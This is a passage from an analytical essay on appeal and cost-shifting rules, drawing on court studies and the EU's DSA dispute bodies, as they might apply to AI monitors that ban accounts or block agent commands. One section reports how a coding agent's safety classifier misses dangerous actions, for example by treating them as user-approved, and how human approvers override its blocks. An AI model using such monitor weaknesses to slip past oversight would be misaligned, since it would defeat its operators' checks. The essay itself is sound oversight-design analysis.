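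The choice varied with the type of contract and with whether the parties expected a long relationship, so even well-advised companies don't agree on one best rule. These companies could bargain with each other, but Katz cites evidence collected by Donohue that standard contracts tend to favour whoever drafted them. Some apartment leases, for example, make the tenant pay the landlord's legal fees in a dispute over rent but don't make the landlord pay the tenant's. AI companies write the terms their users accept, so finding a cost rule in those terms would be weak evidence that it served both sides.

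### Rules that favour one side

In Israel, judges decide in each case whether the loser should pay. Eisenberg, Fisher and Rosen-Zvi found in *When Courts Determine Fees in a System With a Loser Pays Norm* that judges awarded costs to the winner 80% of the time but often protected individuals. When an individual won an injury case or a similar claim against a company, the company paid both sides' costs in 99% of cases. When the company won, it still paid its own costs in 52% of cases.

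The judges had in effect created one-way cost shifting for many individuals. Their discretion also made costs awards harder to predict. In one district, they refused costs to about 75% of the plaintiffs who won property cases, so someone deciding whether to sue there could not have relied on the general rule. The study does not cover whether the judges' decisions led more people to sue.

The American civil rights law of 1976 introduced one-way cost shifting in favour of people who sued over violations of their constitutional rights. Katz reports that Schwab and Eisenberg found little evidence that lawsuits increased afterwards. They found some evidence that plaintiffs went to trial more often and won a smaller share of their trials, which would make sense if the promise of fees led them to hold out for better settlements. The estimated effects were small, and some courts had already been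 awarding fees before the law changed, which would hide part of any increase.

Experiments can change the cost rule and nothing else. Katz describes several in which Rowe and various colleagues asked law students and practising lawyers how they would bargain over hypothetical cases. Some participants were given a rule that a party had to pay extra legal costs if it refused an offer and then did no better at trial. The rule had little effect on whether law students accepted an offer. Among lawyers, it raised the maximum that defendants would offer but not the minimum that plaintiffs would accept.

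In civil rights cases, the same rule had a larger effect when it replaced one-way cost shifting. Plaintiffs lowered the minimum they would accept to settle, presumably because they now had something to lose. Katz takes these experiments to show that cost shifting matters most when it favours one side and that side is cautious or short of money. The participants had no money of their own at stake, so they may have been bolder than real litigants.

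### Do higher costs remove the weak claims?

Claims by British workers fell by about four-fifths when they had to pay, and patent lawsuits increased when losing became cheaper. Florida's records don't contradict this, since neither study establishes how many patients never made a claim. The American civil rights law is the main exception, possibly because an immediate fee affects people more than the promise of a payment that depends on winning and may be years away.

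As theory predicts, costs seem to deter mainly weak claims when only losers pay, but not when everyone pays in advance. Florida charged only those who lost, and the plaintiffs who remained won more of their trials. In England's intellectual property court, limiting what losers owed was associated with a lower win rate among smaller plaintiffs. British employment tribunals charged everyone in advance, and the success rate fell.

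But three reforms alone can't establish the pattern. They also differed in the size of the charge, the type of dispute and the amount at stake, and each win rate omits settled cases. None of the three tested a refundable deposit, which might deter weak appeals as effectively as loser-pays does, or might deter people who can't spare the money for a few weeks.

### What carries over to AI monitors

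In a medical malpractice lawsuit, the patient's lawyer and the doctor's insurer usually both assess the chances of success. In the United States, lawyers take 97% of personal injury cases for a share of the award, according to Vargo. They get nothing if they lose, so they have good reason to turn weak cases away. They also tend to pay for experts and other expenses in advance, and rarely ask a client who loses to repay them. Insurers likewise cover doctors' legal expenses, which is why Florida's data came from insurance companies.

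Few people who lose an AI account have insurance or a lawyer working for a share of the winnings. A lawyer who took a third of a €20 claim would earn less than €7, and there is little reason to insure against such a small loss. So users have to estimate their own chances and pay their own costs. If lawyers did much of the filtering of weak claims in Florida, a loser-pays rule would filter AI appeals less well, especially if the operator doesn't explain why it closed the account.

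Losing can also be ruinous when costs are high and nobody shares the risk. Vargo describes Pauline Hughes, an Englishwoman who sued over her husband's death after gall bladder surgery. She won $396,000, but the doctors appealed successfully, leaving her with nothing from the case and $290,000 in legal bills. Public outcry later brought the bills down to $216,000. An appeal to an AI company would cost far less, unless an expensive outside body decided it.

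Operators may also struggle to collect from users who lose their appeals. Florida's law exempted insolvent losers from paying, and a banned user could avoid paying by ignoring the bill. An operator could charge a stored payment card or deduct the money from a prepaid balance, but this would mainly affect paying customers. A fraudster with many throwaway accounts would have little to deduct from. Loser-pays would then deter legitimate businesses with weak cases more than it deterred fraudsters.

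The tribunal fees are a closer match for account bans because they applied to individuals, many with small sums at stake. A £390 fee for a £600 wage claim is proportionally the same as a €13 fee to contest the loss of a €20 account. If users responded as British workers did, the operator would receive far fewer appeals, and its overturn rate could rise or fall. If the rate fell, the monitor might appear to have improved.

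Even the closest match differs in an important way, because a worker who wins usually receives money, whereas a banned user mostly wants the account back and can often open one with a competitor instead. A small fee might therefore make many wrongly banned users leave rather than appeal. But someone with years of work stored in an account might pay almost any fee, whatever their chance of winning.

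An operator, unlike a court, can test whom a deposit deters. It could randomly assign flagged users to different deposits, with a free appeal for some, and have reviewers check a sample of the accounts whose owners never appealed. Comparing the groups would show whether each deposit had deterred mostly violators or mostly people who had been wrongly flagged. The researchers who studied Florida and the British tribunals had to infer this from the claims people brought, because nobody ruled on the others.

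## What happens when the platform pays for almost every appeal?

Since 2024, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act has let social media users in the European Union appeal a platform's decision to an independent body, usually for free. The platform pays the body's fee whether or not the user wins. This system is the closest thing yet to a large-scale test of making the operator pay for appeals.

A user can challenge the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Someone who reported a post can also challenge the platform's decision to leave it up. The outside bodies therefore hear about false negatives as well as false positives.

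### The cost rule and the prices

Prighter's *Out-of-court dispute settlement* reproduces the article, which requires the platform to pay all of the dispute settlement body's fees and reimburse the user's other reasonable expenses if the body decides for the user. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless the body finds that the user "manifestly acted in bad faith". Users pay nothing or a nominal fee to file. The body's charges to the platform can't exceed the body's own costs.

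This goes further than one-way cost shifting, because a platform that wins still owes the reviewer's fee. The article implies this by freeing losing users from repaying any fees that the platform has paid or is due to pay. Daniel Holznagel, a German judge and one of the rule's main critics, reads the article the same way in *Art. 21 DSA*.

A platform's bill therefore depends mostly on how many users complain and hardly at all on how often the platform is wrong. Losing a case adds only the user's expenses to the bill, and it isn't clear what those include. According to ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), users have asked platforms to repay filing fees, legal costs and time spent collecting evidence. The network, an association of the outside bodies, wants regulators to specify which of these count.

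The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement, and a dissatisfied user can still go to court.

National regulators certify the bodies, and the user chooses among them. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine bodies in eight countries. Each body sets its own prices. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists the prices of an Italian body. For a basic case, which needs no more than two hours of work, that body charges platforms as follows:

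| What the platform does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Reverses its decision before the ruling | €250 |
| Supplies the evidence and wins | €500 |
| Supplies the evidence and loses | €500, plus the user's reasonable expenses |
| Does not respond, and loses | €500, plus the user's reasonable expenses |

A ruling on a complex case costs up to €1,500. If a complaint is inadmissible, ADR Center covers the cost and doesn't send the complaint to the platform.

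Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, started out much cheaper. A 2024 version of its *Rules of Procedure* set a fee of €95 per decision for the platform and €5 for the user. The €5 worked as a deposit. Users who won got it back, and if they lost, it went towards the platform's bill. Filing is now free, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which doesn't state the current fee for platforms. The ODS Network thinks that bodies should justify their fees to regulators rather than in such reports, which makes it hard for outsiders to check that fees stay within costs.

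### What the outside bodies decided

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided more than 10,200 of them.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
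| Platform upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of these decisions, mostly because platforms often failed to send the content to the reviewer. When a reviewer did see the content, users won only 59% of the time.

User Rights, a body in Berlin, reported similar results for 2025. It received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. The platform's original decision did not stand in 84.4% of the proceedings User Rights concluded, or in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. These numbers come from Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights.

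About half of the complaints to each body were inadmissible or ineligible. Some users probably filed carelessly because it was free, but the system is also confusing. Around half of User Rights' rejections concerned disputes it considered outside the scope of Article 21, and the bodies have different roles. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) tested the system with reports of illegal content. HateAid sent only two of its 50 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which checks posts against the platform's own rules but doesn't decide whether they are illegal.

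Far more people complain to the platform itself. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions internally, in a process that platforms can't leave to automated systems alone. Platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions. Anthropic reversed roughly 11% of the account bans that users appealed in early 2026.

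The gap between 30% and 59% doesn't prove that platforms' own reviewers are careless. Users can go straight to an outside body, so the platform may not have reviewed a case twice before the outside body sees it. The types of case also differ. In 39% of eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, the complainant wanted the platform to take down somebody else's content. The Centre sided with these complainants 63% of the time after review, and with users who wanted their own content back 52% of the time. Three civil society groups brought about half of the cases behind the 63% figure, and they presumably picked clear violations.

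Still, some internal appeals may give reviewers too little information. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree with a decision, EUbusiness reports.

Account suspensions are the closest match to an AI company's bans, and the appeals system has barely worked for them. They made up 44% of eligible disputes, more than 5,000 cases, but Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. This is weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts, because the sample is small and the platforms determined which cases were in it. If they mostly sent material when they expected to win, the true error rate among contested suspensions is higher than 35%.

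Even users who win their appeals have to wait. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and someone who needs an AI account for work would have replaced it by then.

### Winning without getting the account back

Rulings don't bind the platform, so a user can win and gain nothing. One of the two outcome measures that User Rights publishes is how often the platform ends up handling the content as User Rights thinks it should. The rate was 64.9% overall, almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These aren't pure compliance rates, because they also include cases that the platform reversed early and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform from the start.

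For users, the more relevant measure is how often the complainant got what they wanted, either because the platform reversed its decision early or because it followed a ruling. The rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

The process can work well when the platform takes part. A Romanian user lost a TikTok account for alleged hate speech and complained to Appeals Centre Europe. TikTok sent the centre the post, and the reviewer found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok said it had followed the recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the user's record.

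Elsewhere, the ruling often changes nothing. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints by the three civil society groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented.

### Why platforms don't send the evidence

When a user files an eligible dispute, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision for the user. The threat of default works in an ordinary court because a party that stays silent can lose money or property, but a platform can ignore a default decision under Article 21. The Centre hears every week from frustrated users who have won by default.

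Ignoring a complaint also costs the platform no more than cooperating. At ADR Center's prices, a platform that wants to stand by its decision owes €500 whether it argues its case or ignores the complaint. If finding and sending the content takes €20 worth of staff time, cooperating costs €520 and gives the platform only a chance of a favourable ruling, which is worth little when it can disregard an unfavourable one.

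Article 21 caps fees at the body's costs, and a default presumably takes less work than a review, so the body probably can't discourage defaults by charging more for them. Pressure to take part would then have to come from regulators. Appeals Centre Europe warns platforms in its rules that failing to engage in good faith may breach their legal obligations, and a breach could matter much more to a large company than the fee.

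Platforms give other reasons for not cooperating, and some are plausible. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content. TikTok often said it couldn't locate the posts, according to Courthouse News. Eder and colleagues point out that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems. Austria's body, RTR, said the platforms' complicated sign-up process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

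If these were only early problems, cooperation should improve with time, but Appeals Centre Europe says the share of cases in which it receives content has levelled off. The number of disputes was growing quickly, though, so the platforms may have been sending more material without raising that share.

Some platforms also dispute the bill. ODS Network describes platforms that restored an account after hearing from the outside body, then refused to pay for the work already done, arguing that no dispute remained. The network thinks the platform still owes a fee, though perhaps a smaller one, like the €250 that ADR Center charges.

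Platforms make a similar argument about restrictions that have expired. In the network's example, a platform removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. When the user complained, the platform refused to take part because the restriction was over. If regulators accepted this, platforms could avoid outside review by keeping restrictions short. An appeals system for AI monitors would face the same problem, since a one-day block can make someone miss a deadline.

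### Bans for "behaviour"

The largest dispute over scope is about why the platform suspended the account. Article 21 covers decisions a platform takes because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Some platforms argue that they banned the user for behaviour, not information, so the outside body has nothing to review. According to the ODS Network, platforms have kept thousands of cases out of the system with this argument.

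The network accepts it in some situations. A platform may ban someone for running many accounts to inflate engagement, for trying to break into other people's accounts, or for logging in from a blocked device. These decisions don't depend on what the user posted, and the outside bodies reject appeals against them.

The network objects when platforms stretch the word "behaviour" to cover posts. For example, a platform might describe five strikes as a pattern of behaviour when it suspends a user, but each strike is for a comment that allegedly broke the rules, and somebody could review that comment. Impersonation is similar, because a user typically impersonates someone through a name, a picture and posts. One sample refusal mentions only "account integrity and authenticity policies", without identifying a particular post or piece of evidence. The network says Meta has no single policy by that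 name.

The network wants platforms to prove, case by case, that a ban was unrelated to content. That seems reasonable, since only the platform has the evidence. But a platform would find it awkward to show an outside body which signals exposed coordinated fake accounts, especially if the user might see them too.

For AI monitors, an appeals rule based on posted information would leave large gaps. It might well have excluded Amir6, the Claude user whose ban notice cited "suspicious signals" about location. It would also exclude most verdicts on AI agents, which concern commands rather than posts. An appeals rule for AI would work better if it covered any verdict that restricts a user or an agent, whatever kind of evidence led to it.

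### Free bets and bodies paid by the case

Holznagel criticized the cost rule while it was still a draft. His *A Self-Regulatory Race to the Bottom through Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) compares users to people "playing roulette with free chips" who collect their winnings in real money. He expected trolls and conspiracy theorists to take particular advantage of the rule, and later predicted that users would flood the outside bodies.

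So far, users have not flooded the dispute bodies with appeals. The 165 million internal complaints come to roughly 80 million a year, or more than 3,000 for every dispute that reached Appeals Centre Europe in its latest reporting year. The ODS Network says its members' data show no worrying pattern of abuse, but those members earn fees from these cases and so have a reason to understate any abuse.

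People defending their own posts brought few of the hate speech cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed. It reviewed 1,433 complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, and only 77 from people whose posts a platform had removed as hate speech. The gap would be somewhat smaller if platforms had always supplied the disputed content, because they failed to do so more often when the dispute was about a removed post.

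Low volumes are a weak defence of the cost rule, though, because many users don't know the bodies exist. KPMG found that 43% of the audit reports for 2024/25 gave a negative opinion on platforms' compliance with their duty to notify people who report content and tell them how to contest the decision. According to the network, one platform puts the information behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". Better notices could bring many more cases. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), the head of Appeals Centre Europe recalls that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024. On 28 May 2026 it received 128.

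Users also stand to gain less than Holznagel's comparison suggests. If getting a post back is worth €20 to a user, a complaint to User Rights is worth about €14 at TikTok's success rate and less than €1.40 at Meta's, and few people would fill in a form for that little. If rulings were binding, free filing could attract far more weak complaints.

As a remedy, Holznagel proposes a substantial minimum fee for users. Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, dropped its €5 charge. It had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but the increase doesn't show how many people the charge had deterred, because over the same year the Centre began to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and user groups submitted cases in bulk.

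Holznagel's other main objection is that the bodies depend on fees per case, only users can start a case, and users can choose the body. A body that often sides with users should therefore attract more cases. Wimmers (2022), in *The Out-of-court dispute settlement mechanism in the Digital Services Act*, also warned of a race to the bottom.

The law offers some protection against this. A body can't charge more than its costs, its members' pay can't depend on the outcome, and a regulator can withdraw its certification. But capping the fee per case doesn't limit the number of cases, and a body with full-time staff needs enough cases to cover their wages. Holznagel doubts a regulator could ever prove that a body's rulings were bad enough to justify closing it.

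The published results neither confirm nor rule out a bias. Appeals Centre Europe upheld the platform's decision in 41% of the cases it reviewed, and in 69% of the cases about misinformation that a platform had left up, so it does not automatically side with complainants. User Rights sided with the platform less often, but it heard different cases. Regulators could find out more by giving several bodies the same cases and comparing their rulings.

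Wimmers objects more broadly that disputes over speech require a judge to weigh competing rights, which private bodies aren't suited to do. He would rather modernise the courts. Users can still go to court under Article 21, but few would sue over one deleted post. His objection is also weaker for many AI bans, since deciding whether a user lives in a supported country doesn't require weighing rights.

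### Paying to give in

Holznagel also thinks the fees could make moderation worse. Since the platform pays even when its decision was right, it may stop removing content whose author is likely to complain, or restore that content as soon as the author complains.

ADR Center's discount for early reversals could lead platforms to reverse correct decisions. Contesting a basic case costs a platform €500, while giving in costs €250. A ruling can't force the platform to do anything, so the platform's chance of winning hardly affects the calculation. A platform that considered only the fees would give in whenever standing by its decision was worth less to it than the extra €250, whether or not the decision was correct.

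User Rights recorded early reversals in 35.8% of completed cases, and the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia in about 10%. The rate was over 50% at one platform that User Rights covers and around 2% at another. These rates don't show how many of the reversals were deserved, because a platform that reverses half of its cases may be correcting errors promptly or avoiding fees.

The final law reduced the incentive to leave everything up, because people who report a post can now complain too, so a platform may have to pay for an appeal whether it removes the post or leaves it up. An AI company that paid for every appeal against a ban, by contrast, could cut its bill by banning fewer people, and strangers harmed by a missed violation could not appeal.

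### Have the fees changed how platforms behave?

There is little sign of it. At the 2024 price of €95 a decision, Appeals Centre Europe's year of rulings would have cost the platforms just under €1 million in total, including about €700,000 for default decisions. The total comes to about €340 for each of the 2,907 cases in which a reviewer saw the content. Such sums might matter to a small platform but not to Meta or Google.

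The differences between companies also suggest that the fee doesn't drive their conduct. TikTok and Meta face the same cost rule at User Rights, yet complainants are about ten times as likely to get what they want from TikTok as from Meta. Company policy, technical systems and the mix of disputes probably explain more of this gap than the fee does.

Outside rulings could still improve moderation by showing platforms where it fails. The Slovak group digiQ complained about hate speech in Slovak, most of which the platforms' automated filters had missed or which had never been assessed. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. Such a pattern suggests that moderation is weak in a particular language, which a company could fix for all its users. Hughes considers such data one of the system's main benefits, but adds that most of the offending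 posts these groups complained about remain online.

To find out whether the fees have made platforms more accurate, researchers would need to check random samples of decisions from before and after the system began. Complaints could fall because platforms made fewer mistakes or because fewer users found the complaint form. A platform that pays the same fee for every ruling saves as much either way, and it can hide the form much more easily than it can improve the monitor.

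## Who should review an appeal, and by what procedure?

Appeals let an operator find some of its monitor's mistakes without rechecking every verdict. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that correcting mistakes on appeal can be cheaper than making the first decision more accurate. People who lose a case often know something about whether the tribunal got it wrong. If they choose when to appeal, the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases, and mistakes are more common among those.

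An appeal fee can deter violators without deterring wrongly banned users only if the reviewer reverses wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment*, shows that even a modest difference can be enough. Suppose a reviewer reinstates 40% of wrongly banned users and 5% of violators, everyone has €200 at stake, and an appeal costs €5 to prepare. An appeal is worth €80 to a wrongly banned user and €10 to a violator, so without a fee both appeal. With a fee between €5 and €75, only the wrongly banned user does.

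The result depends on everyone having the same amount at stake. With the same reviewer, a wronged user who values the account at €20 expects to gain €8 from an appeal, less than the violator's €10, so any fee high enough to deter the violator also deters the user. A refundable deposit doesn't work either, because it would have to be above €5.26 to deter the violator and below €5 to avoid deterring the user.

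### What a worse reviewer costs

The net gain from an appeals process is the number of wrongful flags reversed times the harm each reversal avoids, minus the number of correct flags reversed times the harm each reversal lets through, minus the cost of the appeals.

In the earlier case of 10,000 closed accounts, the monitor closed 1,000 wrongly, and the reviewer reversed 80% of those that users appealed. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer reverses only 40%. In both cases, preparing and reviewing an appeal is assumed to cost €25, and a reinstated violator is assumed to do €100 of harm.

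| Rule | Wrongful flags the reviewer reverses on appeal | Appeals | Wrongful flags reversed | Correct flags reversed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free review | 80% | 5,500 | 800 | 225 | −€72,000 |
| Free review | 40% | 5,500 | 400 | 225 | −€116,000 |
| Loser pays | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | €63,000 |
| Loser pays | 40% | 500 | 200 | 0 | €27,500 |

Under loser-pays, halving the reviewer's accuracy cuts the number of corrected mistakes by three-quarters. A wronged user with €20 at stake now has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of owing €25. The expected gain is €8 and the expected cost is €15, so all 500 such users stop filing. They would file again only if the reviewer reversed more than 56% of wrongful flags.

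Mistakenly reinstating violators can eliminate the benefit of loser-pays. If the reviewer reinstated more than 11% of violators instead of 5%, appealing would be worthwhile for all 4,500 violators with €200 at stake.

Free review loses money in both rows, mainly because of the violators' appeals. But the calculation leaves out anything the operator learns from the rulings, and losing an account would cost many businesses far more than €200.

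### How accurate are reviewers?

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier works like an automatic appeal, because it re-examines everything the fast first stage flags. The error rates given earlier imply that it reversed about 95% of the wrongful blocks and 11% of the correct ones, although the 11% is based on only 52 dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, which means it reversed about 4% of the correct blocks.

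In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to the code) hasn't approved overwriting the project's history. A reviewer who could check with the user would avoid many of these mistakes.

In one large experiment, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). If a tester's approval could have overruled the classifier, the testers would have undone 800 of its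 937 blocks. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show who is better at recognising harmless ones. An appeal reviewer also knows that somebody disputes the verdict, which should make them more alert than a developer clicking through prompts.

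Repetition is a bigger worry for appeals. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may disagree with plans more often, but they also seem to read them more carefully.

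Someone who reviews appeals all day might develop the opposite habit and reject everything. Only about one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in early 2026. If those rulings were right, a reviewer who rejected every appeal unread would have been correct about 90% of the time but helped nobody. An operator could easily miss this in its usual quality statistics. It would do better to slip test cases with known answers into the queue, including wrongful bans, and count how many of the wrongful bans each reviewer catches. Lawfare similarly recommends that government agencies test their appeal procedures on real-world examples before launch.

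Working conditions can make reviewers perform even worse. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers set volume targets and many employees didn't check them properly. In Poland, advisers could overrule an algorithm that categorized jobseekers, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An operator that requires hundreds of decisions a day from each reviewer should expect similar results.

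### Independence from the monitor and the operator

Claude Code's second stage receives exactly the same input as the first, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning. The system can therefore reuse almost all of the first stage's processing, so the second stage takes little extra compute. It can correct a hasty judgement, but it still lacks any crucial fact missing from the input.

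Suppose a monitor wrongly closes 1,000 accounts, 600 because it reviewed them too quickly and 400 because it mistakes a legitimate line of work for fraud. If the same model takes more time on appeal, it might correct 95% of the hasty mistakes and none of the others, reinstating 570 accounts. A different reviewer that corrected only 70% of each kind would reinstate 700. The 400 users whose work was mistaken for fraud would also lose every further appeal to the original model.

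A human reviewer isn't automatically independent of the monitor either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. The operator could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the monitor's. But reviewers would take longer, and would sometimes miss evidence that the monitor had correctly picked out.

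Reviewers who work for the operator may also favour it. In field experiments involving 1,400 professionals, the European Commission's research centre found that employees who worked with AI recommendations on hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An AI company's staff might uphold too many bans to avoid blame for a later disaster, or reinstate too many paying customers.

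Outside reviewers avoid this conflict of interest but may disagree with each other. In England, parents whose child is refused a school place can appeal for free to an independent panel. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) reports that about one in five appeals succeeds. But success rates for secondary schools in 2024/25 ranged from zero in some local authorities to 95% in Sunderland, where panels upheld 39 of 41 appeals. Some of the variation must come from differences in the cases, but Cerrone and colleagues think it also reflects different interpretations of the same code.

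Inconsistent rulings make appeals less useful as a check on the first decision. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) finds that when nobody can predict the ruling, the first decision-maker aims for what the appeals court is expected to decide, which may be wrong in that case. Shavell also points out that if only one side can appeal, nobody reviews mistakes in that side's favour. If banned users can take a rejection to an outside body but nobody can challenge a reinstatement, a reviewer who wants to avoid being overruled has a reason to reinstate. The operator should therefore also have someone check a sample of successful appeals.

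### What the reviewer should decide

A reviewer could check only whether the user broke the rule, or also consider whether the penalty was too harsh. School admission appeals come in both forms. Panels in Northern Ireland uphold an appeal only if the school misapplied its admission criteria and the child would otherwise have had a place. English panels can also uphold an appeal because the family's reasons for wanting the place outweigh the school's reasons for refusing it.

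Cerrone and colleagues tested simplified versions of these rules with 1,022 participants, who received school places by one of two methods and could then appeal. Under a strict appeal rule, participants won if a school had passed them over for someone with lower priority. Under the other rule, the outcome depended partly on chance. The strict rule corrected priority violations with almost no wasted places, while the chance-based rule sometimes disturbed assignments that had been correct.

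A strict rule is therefore probably best for deciding whether an account belongs to someone in an unsupported country. For a permanent ban, the reviewer should also be able to reduce the penalty. Someone who broke a minor rule by accident and would lose years of work has a good case for a warning instead of a ban, even though the monitor correctly flagged the violation.

Even with clear rules, however, the participants filed many appeals that could not succeed, and they passed up about three in ten appeals that were certain to succeed and would have benefited them. Real users of AI services, who know less about their chances, may do worse.

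### A cheap check before a full review

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. It proposes letting appellants choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary review, after which the court either ends the appeal or hears it in full. In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review shows whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%.

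On these figures, a case that starts with less than about a 23% chance of success isn't worth reviewing. One between 23% and 69% should get a preliminary review, and one above 69% should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell leaves the choice to appellants because they know the most about their own chances and would save money by dropping a weak case early.

An AI company could have a model do the preliminary review. Suppose that, in the 10,000-account case with free review, a model reads each appeal for €1 and passes 90% of wronged users and 20% of violators to the original reviewer. The reviewer charges €20 per appeal and reinstates 80% of the wronged users and 5% of the violators who reach that stage. If the model and the reviewer make independent mistakes, a violator's chance of reinstatement falls from 5% to 1%. For a violator with €200 at stake, an appeal is then worth €2, less than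 the €5 it costs to prepare, so violators stop filing even without a fee. The review bill falls from €110,000 to €19,000, but the reviewer reinstates 720 wronged users instead of 800.

If the same violators fool both the model and the reviewer, violators' chance of winning an appeal stays at 5%. All 4,500 violators with €200 at stake then keep filing, and the bill is €41,500. Whether a free system attracts weak appeals can therefore depend on how independent the two reviewers are. Violators also have to know how poor their chances are, because anyone who estimates them above 2.5% will still file.

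### How much to tell the appellant

A user who doesn't know which session led to a ban can't explain what they were doing in it. Lawfare argues that government contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. It also recommends letting people raise relevant facts that the automated system did not account for.

But violators learn from disclosure too. If telling users more about the evidence raised the share of wrongful flags reversed on appeal from 40% to 80%, it would add €35,500 to the net gain in the 10,000-account case under loser-pays. At €100 of harm per violation, that benefit would disappear if disclosure led to more than 355 extra violations that the monitor misses, or about one for every 25 violators it flagged.

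The risk of showing users the evidence against them depends on the type of evidence. Quoting a user's own messages reveals little about how the monitor works, but listing the signals that link fake accounts could help a fraudster avoid them. The operator can usually tell the user which rule and conduct are at issue while keeping its detection methods confidential. An outside reviewer could still see everything, but would have to question the secret evidence on the user's behalf, because the user can't rebut evidence they haven't seen.

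### Whether the verdict stands during the appeal

Keeping the ban in force during the appeal costs a wronged user money, but lifting it means a violator can keep doing harm. Under free review in the 10,000-account case, about 82% of appellants are violators. At that share, a ban that costs a wronged user €5 a day should stay in force during the appeal if a violator would otherwise do more than about €1.11 of harm a day.

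Under loser-pays, only wronged users appeal, but lifting every ban as soon as the user appeals would give violators a new reason to file. A violator with €200 at stake expects to pay €23.75 for a chance of winning worth €10. If the operator restores access worth €1 a day during a two-week appeal, the total benefit rises to €24 and the violator files. The operator can reduce this incentive by deciding quickly or by restoring only part of the service, such as access to old conversations.

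An agent's blocked command should usually stay blocked until a reviewer decides the appeal, because some deletions are permanent and leaked data can't be recalled. A delay of a few minutes generally does much less harm.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines who loses. The operator has the logs and wrote the rule, so it should have to show what the user did and why the rule covers it. The user should have to supply information the operator lacks, such as the contract that authorised a security test. Users should not have to prove a negative, for instance that they never shared their password.

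A flag is strong evidence if the monitor is calibrated and acts only above 95% confidence, because such a monitor is rarely wrong. But outsiders can't check the calibration, and most flags may be wrong when violations are rare. An operator can reasonably demand more certainty to uphold a ban than to impose one, because the monitor had to act quickly and the reviewer has time to gather evidence.

The reviewer probably should not treat the appeal itself as evidence that the user was wronged. If a fee deterred everyone except wronged users from appealing, a reviewer who knew this could reinstate every appellant without reading the case. Violators would soon notice and start appealing too. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's 1995 model for assuming that judges ignore this information. Shavell replied that judges are expected to decide on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure had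 told him that it would be unseemly, and perhaps grounds for reversal, for a judge to cite the fact that someone had appealed. The same rule makes sense for an AI company, because otherwise its fee would stop deterring violators from appealing.

### Deadlines and reasons

A late reversal may be worth very little. A freelancer who loses €30 for each day without their account would lose €420 in two weeks and €1,950 in 65 days, the average time Appeals Centre Europe took to decide. European Parliament member Pascal Arimont, citing HateAid's tests of large platforms, noted that cases often remained undecided for more than 90 or 180 days (Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

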